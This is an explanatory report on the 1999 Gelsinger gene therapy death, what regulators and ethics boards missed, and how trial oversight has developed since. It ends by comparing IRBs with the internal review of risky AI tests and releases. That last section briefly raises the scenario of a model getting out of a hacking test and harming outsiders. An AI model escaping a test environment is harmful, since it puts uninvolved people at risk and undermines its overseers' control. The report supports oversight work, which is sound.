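Two FDA officials discovered most of the failures in the Penn trial by reading the institute's records. Mike Rashti, an investigator from the agency's Philadelphia office, and Thomas Eggerman, the medical officer who spoke at the NIH meeting, began on November 30, 1999, and finished on January 19, 2000. Their visits took sixteen days, according to the outside panel's report in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac. They found out-of-date ammonia tests, missing laboratory results, unlisted changes to the protocol and inaccurate reports to the IRBs. Reviewers had read the team's documents for more than two years and missed all of these problems.

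The inspectors had an advantage over those reviewers, since they knew that someone had died and knew which trial to examine. Some of the evidence was also in the FDA's files. On December 9, nine days after the inspection began, Eggerman told the NIH meeting that the team had not called the agency between subjects 013 and 014. The FDA knew which calls it had received, and it had held the team's written summary of both cases since January. Its staff could have noticed months before Gelsinger arrived that the team had not halted the trial when it should have.

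### From the hold to the settlements

The team stopped the OTC trial when Gelsinger died. On January 21, 2000, two days after the inspection ended, the FDA put all eight of the institute's drug applications on hold. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *University's Statement in Response to FDA Action* (2000) reports that this suspended five other trials, in cystic fibrosis, muscular dystrophy and several cancers. The inspection had concerned only the OTC trial, but in its letter to the institute, the FDA (2000) reasoned that the other trials might have similar faults, which would expose their subjects to "a significant and unreasonable risk". It told the institute to name everyone responsible for monitoring and to report, for each study, whether the investigators had followed the protocol.

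In February the institute sent a 28-page reply that admitted some lapses but denied that they had led to the death, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. On March 3 the FDA rejected nearly all of the institute's answers in a 20-page warning letter and kept the hold in place, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported. Penn announced on May 24 that the institute would stop running clinical trials (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, *University of Pennsylvania Announces Series of Actions to Strengthen Oversight*, 2000). The second warning letter, in July, dealt with the animal experiments.

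The Gelsinger family sued in September 2000 and had settled by early November. Later that month, the FDA moved to disqualify Wilson from receiving experimental drugs, which would have barred him from working as a clinical investigator. He replied in writing the following March. In February 2002, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Wilson's Explanation Rejected*, the agency found his explanations inadequate and offered him a hearing.

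The federal case ended in civil settlements on February 9, 2005. Penn agreed to pay $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center, Batshaw's employer, agreed to pay $514,622, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The government had brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money obtained through false statements. It alleged that the investigators and their institutions had made such statements to the NIH, the FDA and the IRBs between July 1998 and September 1999, a period that began within days of the first severe liver reading.

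The settlements also restricted the three investigators:

- Wilson could not sponsor a trial regulated by the FDA for five years. He had to complete training and then spend three years working under outside supervision, on one study at a time.
- A special monitor would oversee any of Wilson's animal research that could affect the safety of people in a trial, and would report to the NIH and the FDA twice a year.
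- Batshaw and Raper had to complete training and work under outside supervision for three years.

The special monitor had to make sure that safety information reached the IRB and the sponsor. If such a monitor had been in place in 1998, Wilson's team could not have decided alone to hold the monkey results for a later annual report.

The institutions and investigators did not admit the allegations and maintained that their conduct had been "at all times lawful and appropriate". Wilson also agreed to lecture and write about the lessons of the trial. His 2009 article grew out of the settlement negotiations, so its apologies came partly from a legal agreement, but he conceded more in the article than the settlement required.

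Because the cases settled, no court decided which allegations were true. On the tenth anniversary of the death, Paul Gelsinger wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Seeking justice for my son* that federal officials had refused his request to publish the documents they had collected. He said the public still did not know "whether the FDA was misled or dropped the ball".

The evidence suggests that reviewers lacked some information and did not act on some that they had. The research team told the FDA late about two severe liver reactions, and reported the monkey results only after Jesse Gelsinger had died. But the FDA had had the liver results for more than six months when it approved the top dose.

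### If the team had applied the entry criteria

Gelsinger would not have received the vector on September 13 if the team had enforced the ammonia limit. His last reading before the infusion was 91 micromoles per liter, and the protocol required less than 70.

But following the limit might only have delayed Gelsinger's infusion, since a few more days of treatment might have made him eligible for the same dose. His earlier ammonia readings had been within the limit, and the FDA complained in its March 2000 letter that the team should have waited to see whether the level came down. It was already falling, from 114 to 91 in two days, and his doctors were giving him drugs to lower it further. Batshaw told the NIH meeting that about two hours after the infusion the level was lower than on the previous day.

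Whether the delay would have saved him then depends on whether high ammonia made the reaction worse. Xandra Breakefield, a RAC member, raised this possibility at the meeting. Batshaw could cite only one mouse study, which had found that the vector did not raise ammonia further in animals with the disease. That did not address whether high ammonia made the vector more dangerous, which was her question. Wilson said the team was considering further toxicity tests in mice whose ammonia it had raised with protein. Penn was right that nobody had shown a link, but one remained possible.

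Following the FDA's request that men be dosed third would have caused a longer delay. The team dosed its 18 subjects about seven weeks apart on average, so finding another woman might have postponed Gelsinger's infusion until November. Her infusion would have given the investigators another chance to see a severe reaction before a man received the dose. If she had died, though, the rule would have spared Gelsinger without preventing a death in the trial.

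### If the trial had stopped at every halt

It is harder to judge whether the death would have been prevented by the halts that the team missed after the third and fourth severe liver readings. The team gave the vector to subject 014 in November 1998 and began the fifth cohort about four months later. The FDA had let the trial continue after each of the two earlier readings and might well have done so again.

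Penn's best evidence that better-informed reviewers would not have prevented the death is the FDA's approval in August 1999. *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, quotes Wilson as saying that the agency already had "comprehensive data" on liver toxicity by then.

However, when the agency was deciding in August, it had information it would not have had the previous autumn. By then three people had received more than three times the fourth cohort's dose. In its 2002 letter, the FDA listed only one of them as having a Grade III toxicity of the kind named in the protocol's stopping table. The fourth cohort could therefore have looked like an anomaly. In The Scientist's *Investigators Ponder What Went Wrong*, Batshaw said the team had been "feeling very good" because liver toxicity did not seem to rise with the dose.

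By late October 1998, all three people treated so far at the fourth dose had had severe liver readings, and the team could not explain the third person's. A monkey that received the trial's own type of vector had just developed a clotting disorder. The team dosed another subject on November 17. A reviewer who had seen the liver results and the monkey data together before then would have had much better grounds for stopping than the FDA had after any single report.

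The two IRBs might also have reached a different decision from the FDA, but they never had the chance to consider these cases.

A halt could have changed the trial without ending it. In its review of the case, *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), the RAC considered whether investigators should raise the dose by equal amounts, instead of multiplying it, once they reach the range where harm begins. The Penn team went from 2×10¹¹ particles per kilogram to 6×10¹¹ in one step. Steps of 1×10¹¹ would have required three more cohorts, or nine more people, before anyone received the top dose. That would have taken about 15 months at the trial's pace.

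The FDA could also have limited the dose, as it did in other trials after Gelsinger died. Patricia Keegan, an FDA official, told the NIH meeting that the agency had identified 12 applications to give adenovirus through the bloodstream or by injection into the liver. Sponsors agreed to stay at or below a total of 2×10¹² particles, and the agency put on hold one trial that exceeded this limit. Gelsinger had received 19 times that limit. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, the limit was about half the dose given to the Penn trial's fourth cohort, where the severe liver readings had occurred.

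That was an emergency measure after a death, and the FDA probably would not have set such a low limit in response to temporary enzyme rises. If every halt had been observed, the trial would most likely have paused and then received permission to continue, perhaps with smaller dose steps or more subjects at the same dose. Any of these changes would probably have kept Gelsinger from receiving the top dose in September 1999, but only a lower maximum dose or an end to the trial would have kept anyone else from receiving it later.

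### Whether anyone could have foreseen the reaction

The *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* reports the RAC's conclusion that Gelsinger most likely died of a shock syndrome set off by the vector. His body released large amounts of cytokines, chemical signals that drive inflammation. This led to abnormal clotting and the failure of his lungs and other organs.

Raper told the NIH meeting that the autopsy found Gelsinger's lungs full of fluid and white blood cells. Between 40 and 50 percent of his liver tissue was dead, but the pattern indicated a lack of oxygen, and there was little evidence that the vector had caused hepatitis. His bone marrow had almost stopped making red blood cells, which probably could not have happened in four days. The team wondered whether he already had an undetected infection or had reacted to a medicine.

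The reaction was therefore different from the liver inflammation the team had been watching for. Wilson said the animal studies had never shown lung complications. After the death, the investigators gave rhesus monkeys the same weight-adjusted dose that Gelsinger had received, from the same batch of vector. All the animals survived with only minor effects on the liver. This strongly supports Penn's view that the reaction was unforeseeable, since the most relevant animal test did not reproduce it even when the investigators knew what to look for.

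But the monkeys may have lacked the antibodies against adenovirus that contributed to Gelsinger's death. Wilson said that Penn screened its colonies for monkeys without such antibodies, and that this might not reflect the human population. Most people catch adenoviruses at some point. Somanathan, Calcedo and Wilson (2020), in *Adenovirus-Antibody Complexes Contributed to Lethal Systemic Inflammation in a Gene Therapy Trial*, proposed that Gelsinger had antibodies from an earlier infection, which attached to the vector, and that his immune cells reacted violently to the combination.

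To test this, they used a frozen blood sample taken from Gelsinger before the infusion. According to a later review, *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*, they mixed the vector with his sample or with serum from healthy donors, then added each mixture to dendritic cells, a type of immune cell. With Gelsinger's sample, the cells released very large amounts of interleukin-6 (IL-6), a cytokine that had stayed high in his blood after the infusion.

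This laboratory result makes the antibody explanation plausible, but it comes from one patient's sample and from a team that included the trial's sponsor, who has an interest in an explanation specific to Gelsinger. The reviewers still said it was unknown why he fared differently from the woman who received the same dose.

Beaudet suggested at the 1999 meeting that there might have been nothing special about Gelsinger. If toxicity rises steeply above some threshold, ordinary differences between people could leave one unharmed and kill another. The doses were also less certain than they appeared. Gelsinger received 3.8×10¹³ particles in total and the woman 3.6×10¹³, although both were given nominally the same dose for their weight. The team used 12 batches of vector in the trial, and the RAC noted considerable variation between them. It warned that poor particle counting could lead investigators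 to give more than they intended. Wilson's tests found nothing unusual in Gelsinger's batch.

These explanations call for different precautions. If the threshold was the problem, the trial needed a lower top dose or smaller dose increases. If antibodies were the problem, it needed better screening. The existing antibody limit would not have helped, because the protocol admitted anyone with a reading below 1280 and Gelsinger's was 80, according to Wilson.

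Under either explanation, the woman's recovery was weak evidence that the dose was safe. If half of all people would have reacted severely, there was still an even chance that the first would not. A full cohort of three without a severe reaction would have excluded only risks above about 63 percent per person. At that risk, the chance that none of the three reacts severely is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 percent, which statisticians often use as the cutoff for rejecting an assumption.

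Blood tests might have given one earlier warning. Wilson showed the NIH meeting that, among the other subjects, the cytokine IL-6 had risen more at higher doses before returning to normal. The team seems to have made this comparison only after the death. If it had measured cytokines after each cohort, reviewers might have seen that inflammation was increasing even though the liver readings were not. They would not have known what level was dangerous, but they would have had a reason to raise the dose more slowly.

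Wilson's claim that the reaction was "unanticipated" is fair if it refers to the mechanism, but reviewers did not need to predict it to prevent the death. They knew that high doses of adenovirus had killed monkeys, and the trial already had limits on who could take part and when dosing could continue. Enforcing those limits could have protected Gelsinger.

### What different reviewers could have caught

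The table compares three equally competent and attentive reviewers. Those with access to the records see the laboratory results as they arrive. The entries describe what each reviewer could have done, which is not always what a real reviewer would have done.

| Failure | Paper review | Record access | Record access and stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team loosened entry criteria without listing the changes | Could find them by comparing versions | Could find them | Could stop enrollment under the new criteria |
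| Team left a severe liver reading out of its 1998 report to Penn's IRB | Could not see the reading | Could tell the board at once | Could halt until the board had decided |
| Team did not halt after subjects 013 and 014 | Learned about two months later | Could object before the next infusion | Could prevent the next infusion |
| Team did not report the monkey results | Learned a year later | Could see them only with access to the cancer project | Could pause human dosing, with the same access |
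| Team dosed Gelsinger with high ammonia | Could not see the readings in time | Could object before the infusion | Could postpone the infusion |
| Team treated a man second at the top dose | Could not see the order in time | Could object on seeing the schedule | Could require another woman first |
| Nobody foresaw the immune reaction | Could not predict it | Could not predict it, but could ask for cytokine tests | Could not predict it, but could keep the dose lower |

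Paper review works best for the entry criteria because the team sent Penn's IRB the full text of the new protocol. For the liver readings, ammonia levels and monkey results, reviewers depended on the team to send the right information promptly, and reading more carefully could not have revealed a number that was missing from the report.

The inspection is the main evidence for the second column. Rashti and Eggerman compared the team's reports with its records and found the discrepancies. A reviewer doing the same work during the trial would have had less reason for suspicion, but several checks required little judgment. For example, anyone with the hospital's results could have seen that Gelsinger's ammonia level of 91 was above the trial's limit of 70.

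A reviewer with access only to this trial's records would not have seen the monkey results, because the institute produced them for a separate cancer project. The reviewer would have needed access to all the institute's work on similar vectors.

In the third column, reviewers can also act when the investigators disagree. The Penn team believed that Gelsinger's ammonia readings were medically unimportant and that the monkey results added nothing new, so it might have rejected an objection based on either. It had already disregarded the FDA's instruction on the wait between subjects. But the investigators consulted the agency about the first two severe liver readings, so a timely objection might sometimes have been enough without the power to act.

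The FDA had the powers in the third column throughout the trial but did not use them in time. A better-placed reviewer would have had to read the results before each infusion and be willing to stop a trial that its investigators believed was going well.

If such a reviewer had been present, Gelsinger almost certainly would not have received the vector on September 13, because the ammonia limit was clear and he exceeded it. He might still have received it later. The outside panel observed in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac that a tragedy can happen even when investigators follow every rule. That is true of trials in general, but it does not show that following the rules would not have helped Gelsinger.

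The FDA's inspection took 32 working days of staff time, if both officials attended on all sixteen days. Doing the same for each of the 206 gene therapy applications active in May 2000 would have taken one person nearly 30 years. But checking a subject's latest results against the entry criteria is a much smaller job, and the Penn team gave only 18 infusions in two and a half years.

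## What outside review of trials has caught and missed since 1999

One common explanation for the failures at Penn was that the reviewers were too close to the people they reviewed. Paul Gelsinger and Adil Shamoo, who campaigned for research subjects, complained in *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (2008) that Penn's IRB consisted mainly of Penn employees. They supported a bill that would have required most of an IRB's members to come from other institutions. The bill stalled in Congress, but many trials since then have had reviewers with no tie to the hospital or university running them. These reviewers have a mixed record, and in several cases their independence made little difference.

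### New offices and a shared database

The federal government reorganized its oversight soon after the death. In 2000 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced an NIH office with a more senior one, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), to oversee research funded by HHS. The FDA opened an Office for Good Clinical Practice a year later. At Penn, the office that supports the IRBs grew from 5 full-time employees to 23 between 1998 and 2005, according to Steinbrook. If the number of studies had stayed the same, the number per employee would have fallen from nearly 800 to about 170.

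In March 2004 the NIH and the FDA launched GeMCRIS, a public database of gene therapy trials that also let investigators report adverse events electronically. Having such a system before Jesse Gelsinger entered the trial probably would not have saved him, although an FDA official told his father, Paul, that it would have. Paul Gelsinger and Shamoo wrote that investigators had reported 95 percent of the adenovirus reactions to the FDA, even though the NIH learned of most of them late. A shared database would have informed the RAC and other researchers, but the FDA, the agency that could stop the trial, already had most of the reports.

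The two authors concluded that research subjects were no safer than in 1999. That seems too harsh, since reforms had given the boards more staff, but the FDA still saw little of what happened at trial sites. It had about 200 inspectors for 350,000 sites, and the HHS inspector general found in 2007 that the agency inspected about 1 percent of them.

### Committees that see results during a trial

A data monitoring committee examines the results while the trial is running, unlike an IRB, which reviews the trial once a year. It typically consists of a few physicians and a statistician who have no part in running the trial and no financial stake in it. Before the trial starts, they agree on a charter that sets out when they will meet, what data they will see and which results would lead them to recommend stopping.

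In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug and who a placebo. A separate statistician, who does know, compares the groups in tables that only the committee sees. The members discuss the tables in a closed session, then advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the figures.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If the committee tests five times for an effect that doesn't exist, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk is about 14 percent. Committees therefore demand very strong evidence before they stop a trial early because the drug works. They generally accept weaker evidence of harm, since stopping a safe trial by mistake is less serious than continuing a dangerous one.

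Such committees existed before Gelsinger died, but mostly in large trials. In 2000 the NIH began asking for monitoring plans in the Phase I and II trials it funded, and in 2006 the FDA issued guidance on how the committees should work. The FDA requires one only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent. For other trials, the sponsor usually decides whether to have one.

A committee that met after each cohort of the Penn trial would have had a good chance of noticing that all four people in the fourth cohort had severe liver readings. But it would have relied on data from the trial team, so a reading the team had graded too low, or a blood test the team had never analyzed, could have misled the committee as it did Penn's IRB. Sponsors also usually appoint and pay the committee's members, and can reject their advice.

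### Six men in London

Periodic meetings are also too slow for a reaction that develops within hours. On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human test of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to stimulate immune cells called T cells. It was meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the unit at Northwick Park Hospital where six of the men received the drug and two a placebo. All six became critically ill with severe inflammation, and several had organ failure. They survived, though one was still in the hospital at the end of May, according to *UK clinical trial disaster*.

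Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The starting dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. This margin was much wider than in Penn's trial, where the top dose was about an eighth of what monkeys had tolerated. But the monkeys were a poor guide to the drug's safety in humans, because it did not activate their T cells as it did human T cells.

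The MHRA found no errors in how the drug was made, diluted or administered, but it did find lapses at Parexel. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reports that the company had no formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover, and *Watchdog condemns drug trial firm* (Kirby and Gammell, 2006) also reports errors involving contracts and patient records. The agency attributed the reactions to an "unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans", not to these lapses.

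The men's lawyers called the report a "whitewash" and objected that the agency had investigated a trial it had approved, according to PharmaTimes' *MHRA verdict on TGN1412 trial finds faults*. The government had also appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to consider how such trials should be designed. An industry consultant quoted in Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* faulted the group for not criticizing the regulator.

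The objection about independence is fair, but it applies more to the inquiry than to the approval. Neither the regulator nor the ethics committee worked for TeGenero, and there is no sign that the company hid a human reaction from them, since nobody had taken the drug before. The weakness was in the plan they reviewed. The team dosed the men about ten minutes apart, and the men fell ill within about 90 minutes, too late for the first man's reaction to protect the others. If the reviewers had required a day's wait after the first man received the drug, one person would probably have been injured instead of six.

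Duff's group recommended such waits in its final report. It also advised investigators to base a risky drug's first dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in people, not only on what animals had tolerated. The group estimated that the London dose was enough to occupy about 90 percent of the drug's targets on T cells. A reviewer with the right expertise could have calculated this from the application. During the investigations, the MHRA said it would not authorize similar first tests without additional expert opinion, BioWorld reported.

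### A fictitious surgical gel

Three years later, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested whether American ethics boards (IRBs) would notice a plainly dangerous proposal. Congress had asked for the test partly because it suspected "IRB shopping", in which researchers choose a board for its speed and price (BioWorld). The investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a gel called Adhesiabloc that surgeons would leave inside women after surgery (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices.

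The investigators sent the plan to three commercial IRBs. One approved it 7 to 0 after asking for little more than a simpler consent form, and recorded that the gel was "probably very safe". The other two asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identifies the board that approved the plan as Coast IRB of Colorado. A news report, *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012), names the others as Argus IRB of Arizona and Fox IRB of Illinois.

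| | Coast | The two boards that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the gel was safe | Did not ask to see the animal studies mentioned in the plan | One asked for the animal results |
| Details of the surgery | Did not ask | One asked for the diagram used to record incisions |
| Forged résumé and medical license | Did not question them | Did not question them |
| Later opinion of the plan | "Probably very safe" | "Junk"; "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

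None of the three boards belonged to the company or knew its supposed researcher. All three relied on documents, and the sponsor would pay whichever one reviewed the trial. But only two asked for the evidence behind the company's assurances. All three missed the forged license, which a call to the state licensing authority could have exposed.

Coast had also accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale, so it decided that no risk assessment was necessary. It could have checked the claim in the agency's online database. One of the boards that refused said the company had seemed more credible because its website displayed an HHS registration number. HHS had issued that number without checking the application, in which the investigators had listed their own fictitious IRB as the reviewer. HHS had three employees to process about 300 such applications and 300 IRB registrations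 a month.

The investigators also advertised their fictitious IRB with the promise "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent them a plan for adding a site to a trial involving invasive surgery. They declined the work, but no law would have stopped them from approving the plan.

The test does not show how often commercial boards fail, because the investigators approached only three and chose ones that required relatively little paperwork. Coast discovered the fraud itself on March 6, 2009, after approving the trial, and its chief executive said the board had fulfilled its duty by reporting the fraud (CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*). But if the gel had been real, surgeons could already have been putting it into patients. Coast announced in April that it would close.

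### Who pays the board

Commercial boards are independent of the researchers but depend on the industry for income. The company that wants a trial approved pays the board and can take its next trial to a competitor if the board is slow or difficult. The same objection applies to AI laboratories that pay their evaluators. A university board has a different conflict of interest, because its institution wants the research money.

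GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that commercial boards reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, although the pandemic may have temporarily reduced the universities' share. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did 92 percent of the commercial reviews in 2021, or about 44 percent of the total.

Speed is one reason for the growth. In GAO's small sample, commercial boards took about a week to begin reviewing a plan, while boards tied to an institution took three to eight weeks. Commercial boards can also pay their members and hire trained staff. A fast review can still be careful, but it is easier for the sponsor to see how long a review took than to judge how well it protected the subjects.

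*How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, a 2025 New York Times investigation republished by Swissinfo, reports that the parent company of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk bought part of WCG in late 2019. Novo had used WCG for 17 trials in roughly the seven years before the purchase, and used it for at least 46 in the six years after. Novo was also testing its drug semaglutide for many new uses in that later period, so the increase does not prove that the investment influenced its choice of board, let alone the reviews. WCG has said that its commercial interests are separate from its ethics reviews.

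Former Advarra employees told the reporters about quotas for processing consent forms, which the company denied. Advarra had also approved a trial in which genetic tests showed that 274 volunteers were predisposed to brain injuries from the drug, but under the protocol they would not be told. Two of the 274 died, and more than 100 other people in the trial had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra replied that ethics panels outside the United States had approved the same protocol. That is a weak defense, but it suggests that payment by the sponsor does not fully explain the approval.

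The conflict may matter more after a trial begins, when a board has to decide whether to act on bad news about a client. At a congressional hearing in 2008, the head of Copernicus, a commercial IRB that later became part of WCG, acknowledged that it had received 83 notices of protocol violations in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and had not informed the FDA. Penn's IRB, by contrast, had lacked the information it needed.

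### Why the RAC stopped reviewing trials

As commercial review expanded, the NIH gave up its public reviews of gene therapy. It had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, whether the RAC still needed to examine individual trials. In 2013, a committee chaired by Lawrence Gostin concluded that the RAC should examine only truly novel ones, because much of the field was no longer new and the committee thought the other reviewers were sufficient.

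From 2016, local boards could refer a trial to the RAC if it posed an unknown risk, relied on an animal model of unknown value or used a delivery method whose toxicity was poorly understood. The Penn trial might have met more than one of these criteria. Only about 1 percent of trials went to the RAC, according to Finch and Gostin, and the NIH ended the reviews in 2019.

That left the FDA and the IRBs, along with institutional biosafety committees, which check that research follows NIH rules on handling genetic material. The panel that replaced the RAC, which operated until 2025, discussed broad questions about new technologies and did not review individual trials.

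The NIH's decision to drop routine public review of familiar methods was reasonable, and the RAC's review had not prevented Gelsinger's death. But the RAC also let outsiders learn what had gone wrong in a trial. When the NIH ended the reviews, it also stopped registering new gene therapy trials and no longer required investigators to report adverse events to it. The public database created after Gelsinger died therefore lost its source of new reports.

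### The gene therapy deaths of 2025

Six years later, several patients died after receiving gene therapies. In the best-known cases, three patients died of acute liver failure after receiving therapies made by Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company. Sarepta sells Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA approved Elevidys in 2023 and extended the approval a year later to patients who could no longer walk. Its vector is an adeno-associated virus, a different kind of virus from the adenovirus used at Penn.

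| Patient | Treatment | When the public learned of the death |
|---|---|---|
| Boy aged 16, unable to walk | Elevidys | March 18, 2025, from Sarepta |
| Boy aged 15, unable to walk | Elevidys | June 15, 2025, from Sarepta |
| Man aged 51 | Experimental treatment for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, in a Phase I trial | Mid-July 2025, from press reports that Sarepta then confirmed |

After the second death, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. On July 16 it announced large job cuts and a stronger safety warning for the drug, but did not mention that the man in the other trial had died the month before. When reporters revealed his death, the company said it had already told the FDA. Its chief executive argued that the death, which involved a different product, was not material to the earlier announcement.

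But the two products used the same viral shell, so the death was further evidence that the shell might harm the liver. Penn's researchers had made a similar judgment about the monkeys in their cancer project. The FDA was better informed this time because Sarepta had reported the death to it, but families deciding whether to accept Elevidys in those weeks did not have that information. Before 2019, NIH rules would probably have required investigators to report a death like this to an agency that could make it public.

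On July 18 the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. The agency could halt the trials on its own authority, but it first sought the company's consent to stop shipping an approved product. On July 28 it said shipments could resume for patients able to walk. In November it limited the approval to those patients and added its most prominent type of warning, for liver failure.

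Other companies halted more quickly. In May, a participant died in Rocket Pharmaceuticals' trial for Danon disease, an inherited heart condition. The company paused dosing, and the FDA imposed a hold on May 23, which Rocket announced four days later. In August, the FDA allowed the trial to resume at a dose 43 percent lower, with at least four weeks between the next patients. These changes, made after a death, were much like those that could have protected people at Penn.

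Intellia Therapeutics' stopping rule worked as written. By October 2025, hundreds of people had received the company's treatment, which edits a gene in the liver. On October 24, a patient treated on September 30 had a Grade 4 rise in liver enzymes, the level above Penn's Grade III. Intellia paused dosing in two large trials, as its protocol required, and announced the pause on October 27. The patient died in early November. The pause came too late to protect anyone already treated, but it kept others from receiving the treatment while the cause was unknown.

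### Whether ethics boards reduce harm

These cases do not show how often review prevents an injury, because a trial that a board improves or rejects seldom makes the news. GAO reported in 2023 that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well IRBs protect people, although federal bodies had been recommending such assessments since 1998.

The effect of outside review is difficult to measure because nearly all regulated trials must be reviewed, which leaves no obvious group of unreviewed trials for comparison. A low rate of injuries might reflect a good board, careful investigators or safer drugs. Officials considered requiring investigators to report adverse events to a central federal database, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the idea after critics questioned whether the figures would be meaningful.

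Inspections mainly show whether boards follow procedures. The FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year from 2010 to 2021. At that rate, it would take 17 years to inspect all of the roughly 2,300 boards in the country. It found violations serious enough for official action in 4 percent of inspections overall and 7 percent of those at commercial boards. The most common problems in its warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which a board could correct while still approving a dangerous dose.

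One proposed alternative is to send boards mock protocols with known ethical problems and see whether they find them. The 2009 undercover test was a crude version of this, and it revealed more about the three boards' judgment than inspecting their minutes could have. Experts have also suggested having outsiders observe board meetings and asking research subjects whether they feel protected, though subjects' answers would reveal little about dangers they did not know about.

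HHS consulted its advisory committee on research subjects, SACHRP, which in 2023 recommended funding research into better measures of IRB effectiveness. Experts discussed several options at a public webinar in October 2024, described in HHS's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). GAO then marked its own recommendation as implemented because HHS had held these discussions, although HHS had adopted no new measure.

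Yarborough (2025), in *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*, argues that researchers should not ask for public trust without good evidence that they deserve it, and considers the evidence for ethics review and other safeguards too weak. That standard is reasonable, but a lack of measurement does not show that review boards are useless. The two boards that refused the surgical gel would have protected real patients from it.

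The government has made some progress in choosing which boards to inspect. In 2024 the FDA found that commercial IRBs reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each commercial IRB at least once every five years.

OHRP has lost much of its capacity to help. Steinbrook (2025) reported in *Outrage of the Month* that the administration had cut the office from a full staff of about 40 people to about 10 and disbanded the advisory committee that had worked on measuring the boards. In December 2025, HHS told GAO that staff reductions were slowing its work on deciding how many boards to inspect.

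## Who reviews risky AI tests and releases

American law requires an ethics board to review most drug trials because they are experiments on people. Testing whether an AI model can break into computers involves no human subjects in the legal sense, so a laboratory doesn't need an ethics board's permission to do it. No American regulator has to approve the test, the model's internal deployment or its release either, so the laboratory makes these decisions itself.

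Such a test mainly endangers outsiders, for example the owner of a computer that the model reaches by mistake. Gelsinger had agreed to take a risk, but nobody asks these outsiders for consent. This difference from a drug trial strengthens the case for outside review. Savulescu argued that reviewers should decide whether the expected harm is reasonable before they ask whether anyone consents to it. When the people at risk can't be asked, that first decision is their only protection. The harm is also harder to bound than in the Penn trial, where one infusion could kill one person, because a model that gets out of a test could affect any number of people.

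Some organizations have created internal boards that work a little like an IRB. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight described a board that reviewed algorithms, mostly in health care and finance. Some boards required a majority or unanimous vote to approve an algorithm, but three had no power over the decision. None of the 17 thought an ordinary IRB was enough, partly because IRBs review only research.

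### Approval inside the laboratory

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make these decisions under a published safety framework. The table shows who had the authority to decide under the versions in force at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory and framework | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors |
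| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Internal safety and compliance councils | Nobody outside Google |

OpenAI's committee comes closest to an IRB because it can halt a release. But the committee belongs to a foundation that owns a large share of the company, so the foundation, like Penn, stands to profit from the work its committee reviews.

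The three frameworks mostly cover models and releases rather than individual tests. They do not make clear who must sign off before a team gives a model hacking tools, and none requires an outsider's approval.

Internal review can also fall behind the work. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic disclosed that in the spring of 2026 its staff had created new training environments, the simulated tasks used to train a model, faster than its internal reviewers could handle. The company later froze changes to these environments for about a month and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Penn's small quality assurance group had been similarly overstretched.

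In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published scores for the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| What they scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole framework | From 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |
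| A senior executive responsible for risk | Median of 0%; Anthropic 75%, three others 25% |
| Internal audit | 0% at seven companies |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% at all 12 |
| A clear policy to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% at four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI; lower at the rest |

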